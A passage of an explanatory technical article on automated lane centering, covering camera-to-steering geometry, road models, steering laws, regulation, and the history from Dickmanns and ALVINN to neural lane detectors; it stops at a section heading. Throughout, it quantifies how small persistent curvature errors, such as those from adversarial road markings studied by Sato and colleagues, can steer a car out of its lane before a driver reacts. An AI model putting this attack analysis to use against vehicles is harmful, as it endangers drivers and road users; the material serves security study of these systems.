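# Automated lane centering: how camera images become steering commands, and where the chain can be attacked

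## What lane centering does and the quantities it works with

Lane centering is a driver-assistance function that continuously steers a car to keep it near the middle of its lane, while the driver watches the road and remains responsible for the driving. The security study *Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) listed Tesla, Cadillac, Honda, Toyota and Volvo among the makes that offered it. Most of these systems find the lane with a forward-facing camera. Software converts the images into steering commands in a series of steps, each working mainly from the output of the one before. An early error, whether caused by worn paint or an attacker, can therefore affect the steering, and how far the car then moves depends largely on geometry.

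### Types of lane assistance and levels of automation

Carmakers sell several similarly named functions that differ in how long they steer. NHTSA's *Vehicle Shopper's Guide*, a leaflet from the US road-safety regulator, distinguishes three. Lane departure warning alerts the driver when the car drifts over the lane markings but does not steer. Lane keeping assist steers the car back into its lane after such a drift. Lane centering steers all the time. SAE's *J3048* (2024), from the engineering association that writes many of the industry's standards, also distinguishes the last two by duration. Lane keeping assist steers temporarily, when the driver has neither signalled a lane change nor begun to correct the drift, while lane centering makes sustained adjustments.

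SAE also sorts driving automation into six levels, 0 to 5, in its standard J3016. At Level 0 the car gives warnings or momentary help. At Level 1 it supports either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it supports both at once. Lane centering alone is Level 1. Combined with adaptive cruise control, which holds a set distance to the car ahead, it becomes Level 2. According to the SAE chart in SAE Update's *Driver distraction a major concern in semi-automated driving* (2022), the person in the driver's seat is still driving at Level 2, even when not steering and with both feet off the pedals. That person must supervise constantly and steer, brake or accelerate whenever safety requires it. Ordinary situations can require this, such as vehicles cutting in or curves tighter than those of a typical highway, on which the car may leave its lane (SAE Update, 2022).

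Lane keeping assist fits this scheme badly. The 2018 edition of SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (J3016) excludes it from the levels, along with automatic emergency braking, but an NHTSA consumer page lists it as an example of Level 1. Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) found in *A Taxonomic Odyssey* that J3016 is still the prevalent scheme despite complaints about its clarity, and that it is hard to propose a clearly better one.

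Regulators treat Level 2 in much the same way as SAE. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) comes from UNECE, the UN body whose vehicle rules many countries apply. It covers systems that provide sustained support with steering and speed, and it transfers no responsibility from the driver to the car. The car must check that the driver is engaged, through hands on the wheel, eyes on the road or both. If the driver ignores its warnings, the car must stop itself. The regulation's introduction also notes that the better the system works, the more drivers trust it and the less they supervise it, a problem that checking hands or eyes does not remove.

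An automated lane keeping system differs from lane centering in that it is a Level 3 system, so the car does the driving and the human must take over on request. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) confines such systems to roads without pedestrians or cyclists and with a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. An amendment raised their maximum speed from 60 km/h to 130 km/h. When the system reaches its limits, it issues a "transition demand" for the driver to take over. If the driver does not respond, the system performs a manoeuvre to minimise the risk, which can include stopping.

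Few cars on sale work this way. BMW planned to drop its Level 3 system from the 7 Series in April 2026, after Mercedes-Benz had made a similar decision; electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026) gives high cost and the small number of usable situations as the reasons. China, by contrast, issued its first two Level 3 permits in December 2025. One covers congested traffic in a single lane at up to 50 km/h, according to Xinhua's *China's first L3 autonomous driving permits pave way for smarter mobility*. With lane centering, the human driver remains the last safeguard, so any estimate of what an attack can do has to include the driver's reaction time.

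### From camera frame to steering motor

In the classic chain, as Sato and colleagues describe it, software first crops a single camera frame to a region of interest, a fairly small area around the centre that contains the road surface and the lane lines. A lane detection model then marks points on the lane lines. By 2020 the most accurate models were neural networks, and many of them used information from earlier frames to steady their output, since lane lines change little from one frame to the next. A curve-fitting routine then fits a smooth curve to each set of points.

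The software derives the desired path from the left and right curves, typically as the line midway between them. The lateral controller then computes the steering angle that best keeps the car on this path, given the car's current state and physical limits. One common type is the PID controller, which corrects in proportion to the present error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change. Another is model predictive control (MPC), which repeatedly optimises a short sequence of future commands and applies only the first.

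A rate limit caps how much the commanded steering angle can change in each control step, both for stability and because the steering hardware has a limited speed. In the production system that Sato and colleagues tested, the cap was 0.25 degrees every 10 milliseconds. The distances they report suggest that this angle is measured at the steering wheel. The command then travels over the CAN bus, the network that links the car's electronic units, to an electric motor that turns the steering.

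Some systems built since 2021 use an end-to-end model, a neural network that outputs a path or a curvature without first detecting lane lines. The same quantities describe the car's motion in both designs.

### Offset, heading and curvature

Lateral offset is the sideways distance between the car and the desired path. Heading error is the angle between the car's direction and the path's direction. A controller needs both. For example, suppose a car travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) is 0.2 m to the right of its path but points one degree left of the path's direction. It is already moving back at about half a metre per second and will cross the path in under 0.4 seconds, so a controller that used only the offset would steer further left and overshoot.

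Curvature measures how sharply a path bends and equals one divided by the radius of the turn. A bend with a radius of 500 m has a curvature of 0.002 per metre, and a straight road has a curvature of zero. Look-ahead distance is how far in front of the car the controller reads the path. BMW's *Algorithm_Lateral* documents an open-source steering module for driving simulations that takes road curvature from two stretches, one up to 2 m ahead of the car and one from 2 m to 8 m ahead. At 30 m/s a car covers 8 m in just over a quarter of a second. A longer look-ahead gives the steering more time to respond but relies on the part of the image where distances are hardest to measure.

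### Bird's-eye view and the flat-road assumption

Offset and curvature are based on distances in metres on the road, but a camera records pixels. Each pixel gives only a direction, so a small mark nearby and a large one far away can fill the same pixels. Determining distance from a single image therefore requires a further assumption.

The usual assumption is that the road is flat. If the camera sits at a height h above a flat road, a line of sight that leaves the camera at an angle θ below the horizontal meets the road at one point only, at the distance

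d = h / tan(θ)

With the camera 1.2 m up, a lane marking that appears 2.29 degrees below the horizontal is 30 m away. Software can repeat this calculation for every pixel and redraw the road as if from directly above. Engineers call the procedure inverse perspective mapping and the result a bird's-eye view. *Real time Detection of Lane Markers in Urban Streets* (2014) computes it from the camera's focal length, optical centre, height above the road, pitch (tilt up or down) and yaw (turn to either side). Lane lines that converge towards the horizon in the original image then run parallel, which makes them much easier to find and fit. The mapping involves no learning, and *MonoMIP* (2026) describes it as pure projective geometry, which predicts no depth and adds no parameters. It therefore takes little computation, but its accuracy depends on the camera values and on the assumption that the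 road is flat.

Even a small tilt of the camera can cause large errors in estimated positions. If the driver brakes and the nose of the car dips by half a degree, the marking at 30 m appears only 1.79 degrees below the software's assumed horizontal, and the formula places it at 38 m. Sideways positions stretch in the same ratio. At that distance, a lane line 1.8 m to the left of the car is placed 2.3 m to the left, while at 5 m the error is only about 7 cm, so parallel lines appear to spread apart with distance. On a straight road with the car in mid-lane, the left and right errors cancel and the estimated midline stays correct, but on a bend they do not cancel. Judged from that one point 30 m ahead, a curve with a radius of 500 m looks like one of 640 m, a curvature error of about 0.0004 per metre. *Towards Inverse Sensor Mapping in Agriculture* (2018) also warns about slight deviations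 in the camera's inclination and height, and mentions the usual remedy, which is to recalculate the camera's position continuously from the lane markers or the borders of the road.

Hills cause the same kind of error where the slope changes. On a steady slope, the car tilts with the road, so the road ahead still lies in the plane under its wheels. But if the road starts to climb at 1 per cent just in front of the car, its surface 30 m ahead is 0.3 m above that plane, and the mapping places that point at 40 m. *SUPER* (2020), a lane detection method, deals with this by solving for the road's height profile together with the shape of the lane. Later detectors often predict lane lines in three dimensions instead because, according to *Breaking Down Monocular Ambiguity* (2025), a flat ground plane cannot be guaranteed on real roads. A three-dimensional method that models the ground as an adjustable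 plane still misses local changes in terrain, according to *Monocular 3D Lane Detection via Structure Uncertainty-Aware Network with Curve-Point Queries* (2025).

Even with a perfectly flat road and a perfectly level camera, the image shows distant road in less detail. The length of road that one row of pixels covers grows roughly with the square of the distance, so a row at 60 m covers about four times as much road as a row at 30 m. The mapping therefore spreads a few pixels over a large area of distant road, and *The Right (Angled) Perspective* (Bruls, Porav and colleagues, 2018) describes the resulting blurring and stretching.

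### From curvature to steering angle

To follow a curve, the controller has to know what the car does when its front wheels turn. The simplest adequate description is the kinematic bicycle model. It merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into one, and it assumes that each wheel rolls exactly where it points. The word "kinematic" means that the model deals with geometry and leaves forces out. With the position (x, y) of the rear axle, the heading ψ, the speed v, the steering angle δ of the front wheel and the wheelbase L (the distance between the axles), the motion is

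dx/dt = v cos(ψ)

dy/dt = v sin(ψ)

dψ/dt = v tan(δ) / L

The last line comes from a triangle. Draw a line through each wheel at right angles to the direction in which it rolls. The two lines meet at the centre of the turn. The wheelbase and the radius R, measured from the rear axle, are then the two short sides of a right-angled triangle, and tan(δ) = L / R. Since curvature κ is 1 / R,

κ = tan(δ) / L, and in reverse δ = arctan(κL).

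BMW uses the second form and multiplies it by the steering ratio, the number of degrees the steering wheel turns for each degree at the front wheels.

Steering angles on a motorway bend are small. For a radius of 500 m and a wheelbase of 2.7 m, δ is arctan(0.002 × 2.7), or about 0.31 degrees. With a steering ratio of 15:1, the steering wheel turns about 4.6 degrees. At 30 m/s the sideways acceleration, v²κ, is 1.8 m/s², a little under a fifth of gravity, which passengers notice but do not mind.

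BMW notes that modelling each axle as a single wheel may be too crude for tight city curves, where the corrections for error must compensate more. At motorway speed, tyres slip slightly sideways, and most cars need somewhat more steering than the model's geometry gives.

Steering by curvature alone would not keep a car in its lane, because small errors would add up. The BMW module therefore sums three steering-wheel angles: one from the curvature of the road and the planned manoeuvre, one in proportion to the heading error and one in proportion to the lateral offset. It divides the heading term by the speed and the offset term by the speed squared. These corrections have to shrink with speed because a given wheel angle accelerates a fast car sideways much more than a slow one. At 30 m/s, with the example car above and the module's adjustable gains set to one, an offset of 0.2 m adds about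 half a degree at the steering wheel.

### How quickly a small error moves the car

The same geometry gives the drift that a wrong path causes. Suppose the path that reaches the controller has a constant curvature error κₑ and the car follows it exactly. After t seconds the car has travelled a distance vt and has turned away from the true lane by an angle of κₑvt radians. For small angles its sideways speed is v times that angle, or κₑv²t. Summing this speed over time gives the sideways drift:

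y ≈ ½ κₑ v² t²

At 30 m/s, a curvature error of 0.001 per metre produces a sideways acceleration of 0.9 m/s² and moves the car 0.7 m sideways in about 1.25 seconds. Because vt in the formula is the distance travelled, the same error causes the same drift over 37.5 m of road at any speed, but the driver of a faster car has less time to notice it.

For a US highway, Sato and colleagues take 0.735 m as the sideways deviation that carries a car out of its lane, and 2.5 seconds as the average driver's reaction time to a road hazard. On narrower local roads, 0.285 m is enough. With the highway figures and a speed of 30 m/s, the formula shows that a curvature error of 0.00026 per metre takes the car out of its lane before the average driver reacts. This is the curvature of a circle with a radius of 3.8 km, which few people could tell from a straight line by eye, and it corresponds to a steering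 wheel angle of 0.6 degrees. In the example above, the dip of the nose under braking produced a larger error.

Cars do not leave their lanes every time somebody brakes in a bend, because the resulting error does not last. The nose comes back up, and in the meantime the growing offset appears in the following frames and the controller steers against it. The drift formula applies only while the error persists, so an attacker has to consider the error's duration at least as much as its size. Sato and colleagues work out the extreme case of a single manipulated frame that makes the controller command a 90-degree turn. The rate limit allows only 1.25 degrees before the next frame arrives, and at 45 mph (72 km/h) the car moves at most 0.3 mm sideways in that time. The drift formula gives nearly the same result, 0.27 mm after 50 milliseconds, because 1.25 degrees at the steering wheel is 0.083 degrees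 at the front wheels of the example car.

### Terms for attacks and tests

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a neural network give a wrong output. The attacker can alter the digital image or the physical scene, for instance by adding a marking to the road. An attack on an image classifier usually aims to produce a wrong label, while an attack on a lane detector aims to produce a lane line with the wrong shape or in the wrong place.

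A white-box attacker knows the internals of the target model and can calculate which alteration will do the most harm, while a black-box attacker has to work from the model's visible behaviour or from a substitute model. Sato and colleagues assume the white-box case, arguing that an attacker can buy or rent the same car and reverse-engineer it. Reverse-engineering is unnecessary for openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system whose code anyone can read.

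An open-loop test feeds recorded images to the system and scores its output, but the steering has no effect on the next image. In a closed-loop test, the system's steering changes what the camera records next, as it does on the road. The controller may then correct an error that looked serious in an open-loop test, or the first small turn may bring more of the manipulated road into view and make the next error worse.

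A closed-loop test can be run from one recorded drive, without a moving car or a full simulator. Sato and colleagues use the bicycle model to calculate where the car would be after each steering command. They convert the recorded frame to a bird's-eye view, shift and rotate it to match the new position, and convert it back before passing it to the system. In one of their examples, the car is 1 m further to the right and points 10 degrees away from its original direction. The reconstructed frame is missing its edges, but the cropped region that the lane detector uses is complete. Because the method uses a bird's-eye view, it assumes a flat road, and on a hilly road its images would be wrong in the ways described above.

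## 1985–2016: road models, steering laws and the first production systems

The chain from lane lines to a steering angle goes back to the Bundeswehr University Munich in the mid-1980s, where the control engineer Ernst Dickmanns treated driving as a control problem with a camera as the sensor. *Computer Vision in Road Vehicles* (Dickmanns, 1986) described "constant speed lane keeping", in which a camera finds the lane markings, automatic steering holds the car near the middle and the driver looks out for obstacles. Dickmanns thought the technology for this was well developed. He also expected drivers to have their hands free for other activities while remaining ultimately responsible, a combination that UN Regulation 79 later ruled out.

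### The road as a clothoid

Computing power was the main obstacle. An image had roughly 100,000 pixels, and Dickmanns and Graefe (1988), in *Dynamic Monocular Machine Vision*, cite an estimate of 1,000 operations per pixel for dividing an image into regions. At 20 images a second, this would require two billion operations a second, far beyond any computer that would fit in a van. They reduced the computation by describing the road with very few numbers and searching only the parts of the image where lane edges should appear.

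Few numbers are enough because road builders avoid joining a straight directly to a circular arc, which would force drivers to turn the wheel to a new angle in an instant. Between the two they put a clothoid, a curve whose curvature changes linearly with distance:

κ(l) = c₀ + c₁l

Here l is the distance along the road, c₀ is the curvature at the start and c₁ is the rate at which the curvature changes with distance. Lützeler and Dickmanns point out in *EMS-Vision* (2000) that a car traces the same curve when it travels at constant speed while its driver turns the steering wheel at a constant rate. The curve is a straight line if c₀ and c₁ are both zero, and a circle if only c₁ is zero.

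Adding up the curvature along the road gives the road's direction, and adding up the direction gives its sideways position. The second sum has no closed form, but for small angles a cubic comes close:

y(l) ≈ y₀ + τ₀l + ½c₀l² + ⅙c₁l³

The first two coefficients, y₀ and τ₀, are the lateral offset and the heading error, and they change as the car moves within its lane. The other two depend on the road's shape. If a straight leads into a bend of 500 m radius through a clothoid 100 m long, c₁ is 0.00002 per square metre, and 60 m into the clothoid the lane has shifted 0.72 m to the side.

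In *Fusion of Clothoid Segments for a More Accurate and Updated Prediction*, Gackstatter, Heinemann and colleagues say the cubic works only for changes of direction up to 15 degrees. A bend of 500 m radius turns that far in 131 m, but a street corner of 15 m radius does so in only 4 m, so the cubic suits motorways much better than towns.

Their paper also describes a subtler weakness. Two clothoids with starting radii of 1,000 m and 250 m can have almost the same shape over the next 50 m if their values of c₁ differ to compensate. Points on a lane line therefore determine the line's position quite well but its curvature at the car rather poorly, and a controller that relied on c₀ alone could receive values that differ by a factor of four for nearly identical lines.

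One clothoid also cannot follow an S-bend. *A Flexible Modeling Approach for Robust Multi-Lane Road Estimation* (2017) reports that, in a simulated double bend with lane points visible up to 100 m ahead, the clothoid's maximum error was about four times that of a spline, a curve made of several joined pieces. The two did equally well on the straight before the bend. Clothoids are still used, however. *Nonlinear Bayesian Filtering for Road Geometry Estimation Using Multi-Source Observations* (Elster and Henrysson, 2026) chains several together to estimate the road when snow or wear hides the markings.

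### Predicting where the lane edges will appear

At a speed v, the curvature under the car changes by c₁v every second. The road model thus doubles as a forecast, and Dickmanns fed it to a Kalman filter, a standard method for combining a prediction with a noisy measurement. Each cycle, about a tenth of a second long, had three steps:

x\* = Ax̂ + Bu  (predict)

y\* = f(x\*)  (project into the image)

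x̂ = x\* + K(y − y\*)  (correct)

The state x̂ holds the current estimates of quantities such as offset, heading error and curvature. The matrix A moves the state forward by one cycle, and Bu adds the effect of the steering command u, giving the prediction x\*. The function f then calculates where the lane edges should appear in the image if x\* is right. The software measures where they actually appear, y, and corrects the state in proportion to the difference.

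The gain K sets the size of the correction:

K = P\*Cᵀ(CP\*Cᵀ + R)⁻¹

P\* is the uncertainty of the prediction, and R is the uncertainty of the measurement. The matrix C gives how far each edge would shift in the image if each part of the state changed slightly. As an example with a single quantity, suppose the predicted offset is 0.30 m with a standard deviation of 0.10 m, and the image gives 0.50 m with a standard deviation of 0.20 m. K is then 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.04), or 0.2, and the new estimate is 0.34 m.

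The software also uses the prediction to decide where to look. Most features move by one or two pixels between images, so a small search window around the expected position is enough. Dickmanns and Graefe note that the relevant regions often make up less than a tenth of the picture. Their driving experiments and other trials never needed more than about ten features.

The filter only projects forward, from an assumed road to an expected image, rather than inverting the camera's perspective as a bird's-eye view does. It uses C to convert the mismatch between the expected and actual images back into metres and degrees. A dipping nose can still cause errors, because f depends on the camera's height and pitch. *The development of machine vision for road vehicles in the last decade* (Dickmanns, 2002) reports that by the early 1990s the Munich systems estimated pitch together with the rest of the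 state, which improved the lateral estimate.

The filter makes brief errors nearly useless to an attacker. In the example above, one wrong measurement of 0.50 m moves the estimate by 4 cm, and the software discards measurements that are too far from the prediction. But if the same false value recurs every cycle and the gain stays at 0.2, the estimate is within about 2 cm of that value after ten cycles, or one second. A false line that departs gradually from the true one is also more likely to pass the outlier check than one that jumps.

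### Steering from an estimated state

The simplest way to steer by camera needs no road model. In the method described in Dickmanns's contribution to the *XVIIth ISPRS Congress (Part B5)*, the system searches one or a few lines of the image for the point where dark turns to bright at the road's edge, then turns the wheel in proportion to that point's distance from a fixed position. This works in simple situations, but the rule produces a steering angle only while there is an error, so the car has to run off its line to follow a bend. The example car from the previous section needs 0.31 degrees at the front wheels on a 500 m bend, so with a gain of one degree per metre it would run 0.31 m off its line all the way round.

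Estimating curvature removes the problem, because the controller can apply the steering angle for the bend directly and use feedback only for the remainder. Dickmanns and Zapp (1987), in *A Curvature-based Scheme for Improving Road Vehicle Guidance by Computer Vision*, demonstrated such a scheme for well-marked highways in a simulation loop with real image-processing hardware. According to *Road vehicle guidance*, a summary on Dickmanns's website, the feedback included the accumulated lateral offset, which slowly removes any remaining steady error. The BMW module described earlier has the same structure without the accumulated term.

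In August 1987 the group's van, VaMoRs, drove more than 20 km of empty Autobahn at up to 96 km/h, as fast as its engine allowed. Competitors were at least ten times slower, according to *Road recognition and vehicle guidance*, another page on that site. Because of this result, the European research programme Prometheus adopted computer vision and dropped its plan to guide cars by wires buried in the road.

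### ALVINN: from image to steering in one network

Dean Pomerleau's ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), at Carnegie Mellon University, used a neural network to turn images into steering directions, without a road model, lane lines or a filter. His paper *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes a network with 960 inputs, one for each pixel of a 30 by 32 image, followed by five hidden units and 30 outputs, with 4,950 connections in total. Each output stood for a steering direction, from sharp left to sharp right.

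In training, the network's target was a small hill of activation around the correct direction, with a height of exp(−d²/10) at a distance of d units from the centre. When driving, the software used the hill's centre of mass, which could fall between two units, rather than the most active output. Pomerleau explains in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* that this made the task easier to learn, because nearly identical images called for nearly identical outputs.

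The first version learned from 1,200 artificial road scenes, which took six hours of computing to generate, and it drove at 3.5 mph. Pomerleau then trained the network on a person's driving, with the camera image as input and the driver's steering as the correct answer. But a competent driver stays in the middle of the road, so the training data contains no examples of returning from the edge. Once the network drives by itself, small errors take it to positions that its training never covered.

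He generated the missing examples of driving errors artificially. From each image, the software made 14 more in which the van appeared to be elsewhere on the road. One version shifted the view seven times to each side in steps of 0.25 m, moving near pixels further than distant ones to keep the perspective right. Another used random shifts of up to 1.25 m and rotations of up to 6 degrees. For each altered image, the software computed the steering direction that would return the displaced van to the point ahead that the driver had been steering towards. Sato and colleagues later used a similar method to alter recorded frames for closed-loop testing. Both methods assume a flat road and require the camera's position and orientation relative to it.

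Long straights posed a second risk, because a run of similar images could make the network forget how to take a bend. Pomerleau therefore kept a buffer of 200 examples and replaced only 15 at a time. In one version, each new example replaced an old one with a similar steering direction, so examples of bends stayed in the buffer. After training on about five minutes of human driving at 4 mph, the network could steer the van at its top speed of 20 mph, on stretches of up to half a mile.

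ALVINN could learn a dirt track as readily as a two-lane highway. Pomerleau considered this its advantage over Dickmanns's system, which was faster but tied to features that a programmer had chosen. No programmer chose ALVINN's features, so it could learn to rely on unsuitable ones. On one poorly defined dirt road with a ditch on the right, the network learned to steer mostly by the ditch. When the van drove back the other way, with the ditch on the left, it swerved from side to side. Pomerleau found the cause by inspecting the hidden units and concluded that such networks tend to use any image feature that correlates with the correct steering. An attacker could exploit this tendency, which is harder to anticipate than a lane detector's reliance on painted lines.

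In 2002, Dickmanns wrote that neural networks for road recognition "seem to have disappeared in the meantime" and that filters with curvature models had become the standard. Since 2021, end-to-end models have brought Pomerleau's approach back.

### RALPH and the long drives of 1995

Pomerleau himself had abandoned ALVINN by then. Its successor, RALPH (Rapidly Adapting Lateral Position Handler; Pomerleau, 1995), combined the two traditions. It sampled the image, then explicitly calculated the road's curvature and the car's offset from the lane centre, without relying on a fixed list of features.

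RALPH first turned part of the image into a view from above. To find the road's curvature, it tried several candidate bends, shifting the rows of this view sideways to undo each one, and then added up the brightness of each column. The sums had the sharpest peaks when the candidate was right, because lane lines, ruts and oil stains then ran straight down the columns. To find the car's offset, according to Pomerleau's patent on the method, *System and method for estimating lateral position*, the software slid this profile of sums along a stored template for a centred car until the two matched best. The shift needed gave the offset. The software could update the template during the drive.

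In July 1995 Pomerleau and Todd Jochem took RALPH from Pittsburgh to San Diego in a converted Pontiac minivan. RALPH steered for 2,800 of the 2,850 miles, or 98.2 per cent, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Look, Ma, No Hands* (2015). According to Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *No Hands Across America!*, the two men worked the throttle and brake throughout. They had to take the wheel on fresh asphalt without markings, under a low sun and in some shadows.

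Later that year Dickmanns's group sent its Mercedes saloon, VaMP, from Munich to Odense in Denmark. It covered more than 1,600 km, about 95 per cent of the way, with automatic steering and speed control, and *Long distance drive VaMP 1995* gives its highest speed as 180 km/h. The two percentages do not rank the systems, since VaMP automated more of the driving and travelled faster. They can also make a system look better than it was, because they measure distance and not how often somebody had to take the wheel. Fifty miles of manual steering could be one long stretch without markings or several hundred short interventions.

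### Two steering laws: pure pursuit and Stanley

Once the software has a path, it needs a rule for following it. Two rules from mobile robotics can be worked out by hand and clearly show the choices in any lateral controller.

Pure pursuit steers towards a goal point on the path some distance ahead. *Implementation of the Pure Pursuit Path Tracking Algorithm* compares this to the way people drive, and mentions that an early version performed well in spite of a fairly major error in the implementation. Let the goal point lie at a distance D from the rear axle and a distance g to the side of the line along which the car points. Only one circle leaves the rear axle in the car's direction and passes through that point. If its radius is R, Pythagoras gives (D² − g²) + (R − g)² = R², which reduces to D² = 2Rg. The curvature and the steering angle for a wheelbase L are therefore

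κ = 2g / D²  and  δ = arctan(2gL / D²)

Stanley takes its name from the Stanford University car that won the DARPA Grand Challenge, a desert race for driverless vehicles, in 2005. The law uses no goal point. It adds the turn that would make the car parallel to the path to a term for the offset:

δ = ψₑ + arctan(ke / v)

Here ψₑ is the angle the car must turn to be parallel to the path, e is the offset at the front axle and k is an adjustable gain. Both e and δ are positive to the left.

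The car from the previous section travels at 30 m/s on a straight road, 0.2 m to the right of its path and pointing one degree to the left. For pure pursuit with D = 30 m, the car's current heading would take it 0.52 m to the left over that distance, but the path is only 0.2 m to the left, so the goal point lies 0.32 m to the right of the car's line of travel. The curvature is 0.00072 per metre and the front wheels turn 0.11 degrees to the right, or 1.7 degrees at the steering wheel.

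If the 0.2 m offset is measured at the front axle and k is 1 per second, Stanley's heading term is one degree to the right and its offset term is 0.38 degrees to the left. The sum is 0.62 degrees to the right, or 9.3 degrees at the steering wheel.

With these settings, both laws give heading error and offset the same relative weight, and the heading error has the larger effect here. Stanley's response is 5.6 times as strong, with a sideways acceleration of 3.6 m/s² compared with 0.65 m/s² for the other law. That is too strong for an error of one degree on a motorway, so a road-going version would need a weaker response or extra damping.

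Dominguez, Ali and colleagues compared both laws with a simplified kinematic controller for city driving, where speed and curvature change often. Snider (2009) tested a wider set of methods in *Automatic Steering Methods for Autonomous Automobile Path Tracking* and found none that worked well in every application. Pure pursuit steers the car along a circle that may require an instant change of steering angle. The controller in *Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Navigation with a Clothoid-Based Lateral Controller* (2026) avoids this by joining the car and target with a clothoid that starts at the curvature of the car's current path.

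### Delay, weaving and cut corners

The choice of D matters more than it may seem. Write T for the look-ahead time D / v. For small errors on a straight road, pure pursuit makes the offset y obey

y″ = −(2/T²)y − (2/T)y′

This is the equation of a damped spring. Its damping ratio is 0.71 for any T, so the car returns to its path with barely any overshoot, quickly if T is short and gently if T is long. A shorter look-ahead would always be better if steering were instantaneous.

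In a real car, recording an image, processing it and turning the wheels all take time, so each steering command fits the place where the car was a moment earlier. The car keeps steering towards its path after it has reached it, overshoots, corrects late again and weaves. With the delay included in the equation, the swings grow without end once the delay exceeds 0.52 T. For a delay of 0.3 seconds, T must be more than 0.58 seconds, which is a look-ahead distance of 17 m at 30 m/s. At exactly that limit, the car would swing from side to side and back every 1.6 seconds. A comfortable ride requires a good deal more than 17 m.

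A long look-ahead, by contrast, makes the car cut corners. The goal point enters a bend before the car does and moves sideways, so the car starts to turn while it is still on the straight. If a straight leads abruptly into a bend of radius R, the same equation gives a maximum cut of about 0.104 D² / R, reached a little over half a look-ahead distance into the bend. On a 500 m bend, the cut is 0.19 m for a look-ahead of 30 m and 0.75 m for 60 m, the latter slightly more than the 0.735 m that Sato and colleagues count as leaving the lane. A clothoid between the straight and the bend reduces the cut. Further round, where the curvature is constant, pure pursuit follows the circle exactly.

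The look-ahead distance also determines how much an error in the path changes the steering. A goal point 12 cm out of place at 30 m produces a curvature error of 0.00026 per metre, enough to take the car out of its lane before the average driver reacts. At 60 m, the goal point would have to be 47 cm out of place to produce the same error. A false path that runs parallel to the true one, 12 cm to the side, would do little harm, because the car would settle on it and stay there. The false path has to keep bending away from the true one to push the car out of its lane.

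### Into production: warnings, torque and polynomials

Carmakers had seen all this work by the mid-1990s, but their first products were much more modest. Dickmanns says manufacturers concentrated on assistance because nobody knew who would be liable for a car that drove itself. One obvious aim was to help drivers who doze off and run off the road. European makers hesitated, while Mitsubishi offered a system on the Galant in Japan in the late 1990s and Nissan followed in the early 2000s. In 2000 and 2001, Freightliner and Mercedes trucks got a camera system that sounded a warning on the side towards which the truck was drifting. Pomerleau and Jochem also founded a company to sell a version of RALPH that warned drivers of commercial vehicles.

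Nissan's system on the 2001 Cima and Honda's on the 2003 Inspire helped to steer as well as warning the driver. Honda used the electric power steering, in which a sensor measures how hard the driver twists the wheel and a motor adds torque in the same direction. A lane function only needs to command a little more torque from the same motor. The steering angle then depends on the balance between the motor, the tyres' tendency to straighten and the driver's hands, so a driver who holds the wheel firmly can override a weak motor command without pressing a button.

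On the camera side, the clothoid cubic became an interface between companies. Suppliers such as Mobileye built the camera and its lane detection into one sealed unit, which passes a few numbers per lane line to the carmaker's controller. Gackstatter and colleagues, three of them from Audi's electronics subsidiary and the Technical University of Munich, worked with a camera that reported each line as a single clothoid segment and often failed in tight bends. In the notation of *K-SMPC* (2023), a line is

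y(x) = C₀ + C₁x + C₂x² + C₃x³

where C₀ gives its offset from the car and C₁ its direction. The curvature at the car is 2C₂ and its rate of change 6C₃. From these numbers a controller can calculate offset and heading at any look-ahead distance.

This arrangement is compact, but the controller receives no image to check the numbers against. It can compare the two lines with each other, with the expected lane width or with a map. If it averages the lines, half of any error in one line enters the path, so a false curvature of 0.00052 per metre in a single line is enough to produce the critical 0.00026 in the middle. Gackstatter and colleagues instead weighted the lines by length, since a longer line carries more information about the road. This is sensible when the markings are genuine, but it would also give a long false line more influence than a short real one.

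Continuous centering reached the market in stages. Mercedes offered steering assistance with adaptive cruise control on the S-Class in 2013. In October 2015, Tesla released a software update that switched on Autopilot's steering in cars built since autumn 2014. These cars had one forward camera with a Mobileye chip, a radar and twelve ultrasonic sensors. Tesla told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, but many felt that the car was driving itself, and steering laws do not address that problem.

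### UN Regulation 79 and the driver's hands

European type approval had no proper category for such a function in 2015. UN Regulation 79, which governs steering equipment, allowed continuous automatic steering only up to 10 km/h. Above that speed it permitted "corrective" steering, which it defined as discontinuous and of limited duration. An amendment that took effect in October 2017 created a category for continuous lane-keeping assistance. The United States does not apply the regulation.

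For passenger cars, the amended text limits the sideways acceleration the system may produce to 3 m/s². That acceleration may build up at no more than 5 m/s³, averaged over half a second. The driver must be able to override the system with no more than 50 newtons of force at the wheel. The car must detect whether the driver is holding the wheel and show a visual warning after at most 15 seconds without hands on it. After at most 30 seconds without hands, part of that warning must turn red and a sound must begin. If the driver still does not respond, the system must switch itself off within another 30 seconds, with a different alarm.

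The safety argument for these rules is that the system is too weak to do anything sudden, and that an attentive driver with hands on the wheel will feel a wrong movement and stop it. The first claim is weaker than it sounds, because on a straight road, a car that builds up to a lateral acceleration of 3 m/s² as fast as the rules allow is 0.735 m off its line after about one second. To keep the drift below that distance for an average reaction time of 2.5 seconds, the acceleration would have to stay under 0.24 m/s², less than a tenth of the legal maximum. A limit that low would be impractical, because a bend with a 500 m radius already requires 1.8 m/s² at 30 m/s.

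Most of the burden therefore falls on the driver. Drivers with their hands on the wheel may well react sooner, because they feel it turn before the car has visibly moved, and even a passive grip resists the motor. The first hands-off warning is not due for 15 seconds, or 450 m at 30 m/s, while a bad steering command can cause harm in a second or two. The warning can therefore help only by encouraging drivers to keep their hands on the wheel beforehand. Most cars of the period checked this with the torque sensor in the steering, which detects a twist of the wheel but not whether the driver is watching the road.

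## 2016–2026: finding lane lines with neural networks and fitting curves to them

Dickmanns's filter and RALPH both relied on patterns of brightness, and such methods work poorly when shadows, traffic or wear interrupt the markings. Neural networks replaced them in the late 2010s. The top three entries in a 2017 contest held by the self-driving company TuSimple all used deep networks, according to *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* (Sato and Chen, 2021). The controller still needs a curve in metres. Least-squares fitting, the usual way to produce one, is far older than the networks and can magnify their errors.

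### How TuSimple and CULane count a correct line

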